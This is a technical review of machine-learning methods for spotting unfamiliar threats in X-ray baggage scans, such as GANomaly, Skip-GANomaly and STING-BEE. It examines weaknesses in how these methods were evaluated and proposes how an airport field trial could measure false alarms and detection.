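One detector in the survey extracts features of harmless scans with a convolutional network and fits a single Gaussian to them, much like the Mahalanobis score with one class. It reached an AUROC of 92.5%. Most later work on baggage instead trained a network to reproduce harmless scans, since such a network should reproduce unfamiliar objects badly.

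### GANomaly

The best-known of these detectors is GANomaly, which Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018) introduced in *GANomaly*. It compares short codes of the original and the copy instead of comparing their pixels:

1. An encoder compresses the scan x into a list of numbers z, the code.
2. A decoder rebuilds a copy x̂ of the scan from z.
3. A second encoder compresses the copy into another code, ẑ.
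4. The novelty score is the sum of the absolute differences between z and ẑ.

Suppose each code has two numbers. A harmless bag might have the code (2, 1) for the original and (2.1, 0.9) for the copy, which gives a score of 0.2. A bag with a gun might have the code (2, 4), but if the decoder leaves the gun out, the copy's code might be (2.2, 1.5), which gives a score of 2.7.

Training minimises three losses together. The first measures the pixel differences between the scan and its copy, and the second the distance between the two codes. The third uses a discriminator, a further network that learns to distinguish real scans from copies, and measures how much the copies' internal features in that network differ from those of real scans. Akcay and colleagues gave the pixel loss 50 times the weight of each of the others because this worked best in their experiments.

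GANomaly was tested on two collections of X-ray images. The first had 230,275 small patches from baggage scans. The network trained on 80% of the 107,472 harmless patches, and the test used the remaining harmless patches along with patches showing guns, gun parts and knives. The second collection had 67,672 harmless images from commercial screening and 4,680 images with expertly concealed firearms, all reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

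### Skip-GANomaly

A year later, Akçay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2019) presented a successor in *Skip-GANomaly*. Its encoder passes intermediate results directly to the matching layers of the decoder, so fine detail can bypass the short code. The discriminator, rather than a second encoder, computes features of the original and the copy. The novelty score combines the distance between these features with the pixel difference.

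The table gives the AUROCs of both detectors on the same collections.

| Items held out of training | GANomaly | Skip-GANomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, patches | 74.7% | 97.2% |
| Gun parts, patches | 66.2% | 94.5% |
| Knives, patches | 52.0% | 90.4% |
| All three, patches | 64.3% | 94.0% |
| Concealed firearms, whole images | 88.2% | 90.3% |

GANomaly detected knives hardly better than chance, which Akcay and colleagues attribute to the knives' simple shape. Skip-GANomaly improved every result. The method was originally meant to reveal weapons by copying them poorly, but its designers acknowledge that Skip-GANomaly's direct connections let it copy them well. They conclude that detection happens in the discriminator's features.

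The improvement was also uneven on images other than baggage scans. In a CIFAR-10 test that held out one class at a time, Skip-GANomaly had an AUROC of 95.3% for cars but 44.8% for birds, which is below chance.

### Whether the weapons were new

The networks in these experiments trained only on harmless images, so the weapons were new to them. This is the most direct evidence that a detector can react to a weapon in an X-ray image without having learned that class of object. However, several details make the figures better than an operator should expect.

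The researchers were already familiar with the weapons. They saved the Skip-GANomaly network when its performance started to fall, and they describe no separate validation images. If they measured that performance on the test images, they chose the network partly by how well it detected the weapons. In both papers, they also tuned the loss weights by their effect on detection.

The sliding window cuts many overlapping patches from each scan, and the papers describe dividing the harmless patches, not the bags, between training and testing. If patches from one bag ended up in both sets, the harmless test patches were unusually similar to the training patches, which would lower the measured false-alarm rate.

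In the second collection, the harmless images came from commercial operations, while specialists had concealed the firearms, so a detector might respond partly to differences in machines or packing. The low resolution makes this more plausible, because if an image 64 pixels wide covers 60 centimetres, a two-centimetre knife blade is only about two pixels wide.

The network may also be detecting metal rather than weapons. In his thesis *Towards Real-Time Anomaly Detection within X-ray Security Imagery*, Akçay (2020) notes that Skip-GANomaly mostly flagged metallic objects as threats. Such a detector would do well on guns and knives, but it might also flag the beekeeper's smoker and miss a plastic weapon. Testing would not reveal this weakness if nearly all the test weapons were metal.

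An AUROC for patches also says little about alarms for bags, because false alarms accumulate over all the patches of a bag.

### Checking one object at a time

A different approach is to find each object in the bag before judging it, as Dietterich and Guyer suggested for photographs. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection*. They packed bottles, hairdryers, irons, toasters, mobile phones and laptops into cluttered bags, with marzipan, screws, metal plates or knives hidden inside some of these items.

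One network located the items, and a second classified each as harmless or anomalous. The first worked very well, with a mean average precision of 97.9%, but the second did not. The table compares the second network's results with those of the same networks applied to the whole image.

| Second network | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Located object | 58.1% | 26.6% |
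| ResNet-18 | Whole image | 58.2% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Located object | 59.3% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 61.2% | 42.8% |

Locating the object first reduced false alarms by more than a third at about the same detection rate, which supports scoring objects separately. But the error rates are still far too high for an airport. If a harmless bag held three such items, and each independently had a 26.6% chance of a false alarm, the bag would have about a 60% chance of triggering at least one.

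The experiment did not test novelty detection, because the second network was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of concealment that appeared in the test. Detecting a new kind of concealment should be harder. The method would at least check a laptop with a stun gun inside, but it might skip a stun gun lying among clothes, because stun guns belong to none of the six classes.

### Marking anomalous regions across four datasets

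Hassan, Akçay and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Instance Segmentation for Baggage Threat Recognition*, tried to locate unseen objects without first recognising the items around them. They trained a very small network, with about 4,900 adjustable weights, to copy 840,241 scans from SIXray, a public collection from subway stations. They used only scans labelled as free of threats. The network then processes a new scan in four steps:

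1. Software adjusts the scan's broad pattern of brightness and colour towards that of a reference scan. It does this by adding slowly varying components of the reference to those of the new scan, while the positions of edges and shapes stay in place.
2. The network copies the adjusted scan patch by patch.
3. Subtracting the copy from the adjusted scan gives a map of the differences.
4. A clustering method, K-means, groups the pixels of this map by colour. Further processing removes small, noisy groups and draws a box around each remaining region.

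The first step is meant to let one network work on scans from any machine. In the fourth step, K-means always returns the number of groups it is set to find, even when the bag contains nothing unusual, so whether a harmless bag raises an alarm depends on the cleaning that follows. Hassan and colleagues also set the number of groups to four for two datasets and three for the others, which an operator could not do for unknown objects.

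They trained their method, GANomaly and Skip-GANomaly on SIXray and compared the F1 scores, which combine precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R). For example, a precision of 40% and a detection rate of 61% give an F1 score of about 48%.

| Test dataset | GANomaly | Skip-GANomaly | Hassan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 12.3% | 15.8% | 48.3% |
| GDXray | 49.9% | 53.1% | 78.4% |
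| COMPASS-XP | 24.1% | 22.3% | 41.2% |
| OPIXray | 30.7% | 34.6% | 65.6% |

F1 scores and AUROCs are not comparable, partly because F1 changes with the share of threats in the test set. Still, Skip-GANomaly's low scores are a reason not to rely on its 94.0% on patches. The higher figures in the abstract of the 2021 paper, such as a mean average precision of 79.4% on SIXray, come from a version with an additional classifier trained on about 5,000 patches showing threats from all four datasets, so they measure recognition of known items.

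The SIXray weapons were also probably not entirely new to the network. According to Cani and colleagues, other researchers later found prohibited items in 2,578 of the roughly one million SIXray scans labeled harmless. If Hassan and colleagues chose their training scans at random, about 2,060 of them contained such items. That is only 0.25% of the training set and may have had little effect on so small a network, but the same labeling error in the test set causes some correct alarms to be counted as false.

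There is also some doubt about the SIXray result, because the threats behind it were probably the same ones that guided the design. The paper reports 210,061 test scans, which is exactly the number of harmless scans left over from training, and 8,929 validation scans, which is the number of scans with known threats.

OPIXray contains no harmless scans, so Hassan and colleagues used it to test how well their method sorts scans by type of blade or scissors, which does not measure false alarms. They acknowledge that the method outlines objects poorly in cluttered bags, and they left 3D-printed and organic threats for future work.

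### From one scanner to another

The four datasets differ in their luggage and threats as well as their machines, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a new scanner. COMPASS-XP cannot isolate it either. Akcay and Breckon describe its six versions of each scene as five renderings from a single X-ray machine and one ordinary photograph.

Comparing copying errors between datasets can be misleading. When Hassan and colleagues trained their network on SIXray, its mean squared error was 72.9 on SIXray but only 21.9 on COMPASS-XP, the unfamiliar dataset. COMPASS-XP scans mostly show single items, which are easier to copy than crowded bags. Training on COMPASS-XP lowered the error there to 10.6, so unfamiliarity did increase the error, but clutter had a much larger effect. A threshold set on one of these datasets would be badly wrong for the other.

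The EDS dataset is better suited to the question. Cani and colleagues describe it as 14,219 images of artificially packed bags from three scanners, with ten classes of everyday items such as laptops, umbrellas and knives. The scanners produce different colours and textures because they differ in specifications and wear. Researchers usually train an object detector on images from one scanner and test it on images from another, which gives six training and test combinations.

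This test measures how well a network still recognises known classes on another machine. Operators of a novelty detector also need to know how many false alarms a change of machine causes. Researchers could estimate this with EDS by setting the threshold on scans from one machine and counting the alarms on scans from the other two. Because the classes stay the same, most of these alarms would come from differences in how the images look.

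### Vision-language systems

Software that detects prohibited items can fail even within a listed category. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *STING-BEE* that a network trained on handguns may miss rifles because of their shape and 3D-printed guns because of their colours. They built STING-BEE, an assistant that answers questions about a scan and can mark the position of an item the user describes. A small network converts image features from a CLIP image network into a form that the assistant's language model can process.

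Velayudhan and colleagues spent about 3,109 hours packing, scanning and annotating bags to build STCray, a training dataset of 46,642 scans. The scans come with written descriptions of each threat, its position and the objects covering it. The 20 kinds of threat include explosives and 3D-printed guns, which earlier public datasets mostly lack.

Among general models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed a blade in one scan and a 3D-printed gun in another, and LLaVA-NeXT mistook the baggage scans for medical scans. These examples cover only two scans and use old models, so they do not show what current general models can do.

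STING-BEE's main advantage for unlisted items is that an officer can describe them in words without waiting for a new class to be added. If the police warn about a new kind of weapon, the officer could start searching for it the same day. This is still a search for a known kind of item, so it does not replace a novelty alarm.

The available tests provide little evidence about how the system handles objects it has never encountered. The 3D-printed guns are in both the training and test sets of STCray. Velayudhan and colleagues also tested STING-BEE on SIXray, COMPASS-XP and PIDray, and claim better results across datasets than earlier systems. But STCray's categories cover all six of SIXray's and all of PIDray's twelve except batons and sprayers. Performance on these datasets therefore depends mostly on how well the system handles changes in appearance.

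STCray is also unsuited to measuring false alarms, because only 949 of its scans contain no threat. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about one of them on average, which is too few to estimate the rate.

Few-shot datasets represent the situation just after someone has discovered a new threat. FSOD, one of the datasets Cani and colleagues list, has 15 classes for ordinary training and five new ones that a system must learn from a few examples. Such a system could be useful after officers have found the first stun gun, but it does not help them find it.

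### Inserted threats and synthetic scans

Airports use threat image projection to train and test screeners. Akcay and Breckon explain that the software usually multiplies a harmless scan by an image of a threat, because X-ray absorption is multiplicative. It can also rotate or resize the threat first. Machine-learning researchers who have few real scans of weapons use the same technique to produce large training sets. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2026 dataset is a recent example of synthetic scans for this purpose.

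The method reproduces the average brightness correctly but not necessarily the noise. Suppose a laptop gives a count of 4,000 photons, which varies by about 63, and the software inserts a stun gun that lets through exactly half. The new count is 2,000 and varies by 32, whereas a real count of 2,000 varies by 45. The inserted region is therefore about 29% too smooth. If the software instead uses a real scan of the stun gun, with a count of 5,000 out of 10,000, the noise in that scan raises the variation to about 42, only 5% below that of a genuine scan. Cut edges, scattered radiation and compression may still leave other traces.

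A detector can learn these traces if every threat image contains them and no harmless image does. The UCL TIP dataset of cargo scans is built this way. According to the survey, its test set has 5,000 untouched harmless images and 5,000 with inserted cars or small metallic threats. The survey lists an accuracy of 97.0% on this dataset, but it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much the detector relied on the objects and how much on the traces of insertion.

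To test whether a detector responds to weapons or to traces of their digital insertion, researchers could insert harmless objects, such as shoes or chargers, with the same software. A detector that flags inserted shoes much more often than shoes in real scans is responding to the insertion. Researchers should also scan some of the same weapons in real bags, since a detector that depends on traces of insertion will miss these more often than inserted ones. A detector trained only on harmless scans needs these controls too, because an unusually smooth patch left by the insertion may raise its score.

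Packing real bags for a dataset avoids the traces left by inserting items into images, but the bags may be packed differently from ordinary luggage. In CLCXray, a dataset of blades and liquid containers, more than half of the 9,565 scans show artificially packed (simulated) luggage. Cani and colleagues report about eight real scans for every simulated one in the training set, but nine simulated scans for every real one in the test set. A poor test result could therefore come from the change in packing as well as from the items themselves.

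### A comparison with industrial inspection

Factories use X-rays to find faults in castings and welds, and GDXray includes images of both as well as baggage scans. "Normal" is easier to define in factory inspection than in baggage screening, where two harmless suitcases may share only their outline. Every casting of one design should have the same shape, and the factory can scan each in the same position, so a hole or a wrong part stands out against thousands of nearly identical images.

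Good results on industrial parts therefore do not predict good results on luggage. They are more relevant to detecting machine faults, because an airport can scan a standard test object in the same position every morning. A change in the object's score would then come from the machine rather than the contents of a bag.

### The specification against the evidence

The table compares the earlier specification for the baggage scanner with the baggage studies described here.

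| Requirement | Support | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Flag an object absent from the training images in a bag labelled "clear" | Partial: Skip-GANomaly separated held-out weapons from harmless patches | Whole bags at a fixed false-alarm rate, non-metallic weapons, bags that a classifier has cleared |
| Keep alarms for rare harmless items at an acceptable level | None | The number of such alarms in ordinary luggage |
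| Ignore dense packing and unusual arrangements | Unfavourable: copying errors were highest on crowded scans | Scores of the same items packed loosely and tightly |
| Ignore slight differences in rendering | Weak: one method worked to some extent on four datasets | The same bags on several machines |
| Notice a sustained change in one machine | None | Scores before and after a known fault or software update |
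| React to manipulated scans | None | Edited files and objects built to deceive |

The most important requirement also has the most support, but the evidence comes from tests on a few kinds of mostly familiar weapons. No study in the table's first row measured whether the novelty alarm finds objects that the scanner's existing software and the officers operating it would have missed.

### What a field trial would have to measure

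A trial could begin with the detector scoring every bag in several lanes, using a threshold fixed in advance, without showing its alarms to officers. This would give the false-alarm rate for whole bags of real luggage without affecting security. If the rate is 0.1% and alarms are independent, estimating it to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 alarms, or 384,000 bags. One scanner handling 18,000 bags a day would take about three weeks to reach that number. The operator should keep separate counts for each machine and repeat the measurement in another season.

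During the same period, staff would send through the lanes test bags containing objects absent from the training scans. These should include plastic, organic and metal objects, some hidden inside laptops or under dense items. For each object, staff should record the classifier's label, the novelty score and whether the officer found it without help. They should also send the same bags through every machine to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the luggage.

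In the second stage, officers would receive the alarms only in some lanes, chosen at random each day. The main result would be the difference between the two groups of lanes in the share of test objects found. The trial should also compare how often officers find ordinary guns and knives, because a novelty alarm can distract officers from them. It should also record how long each additional search takes. CT scanners need a separate trial, since none of the results above apply to them directly.
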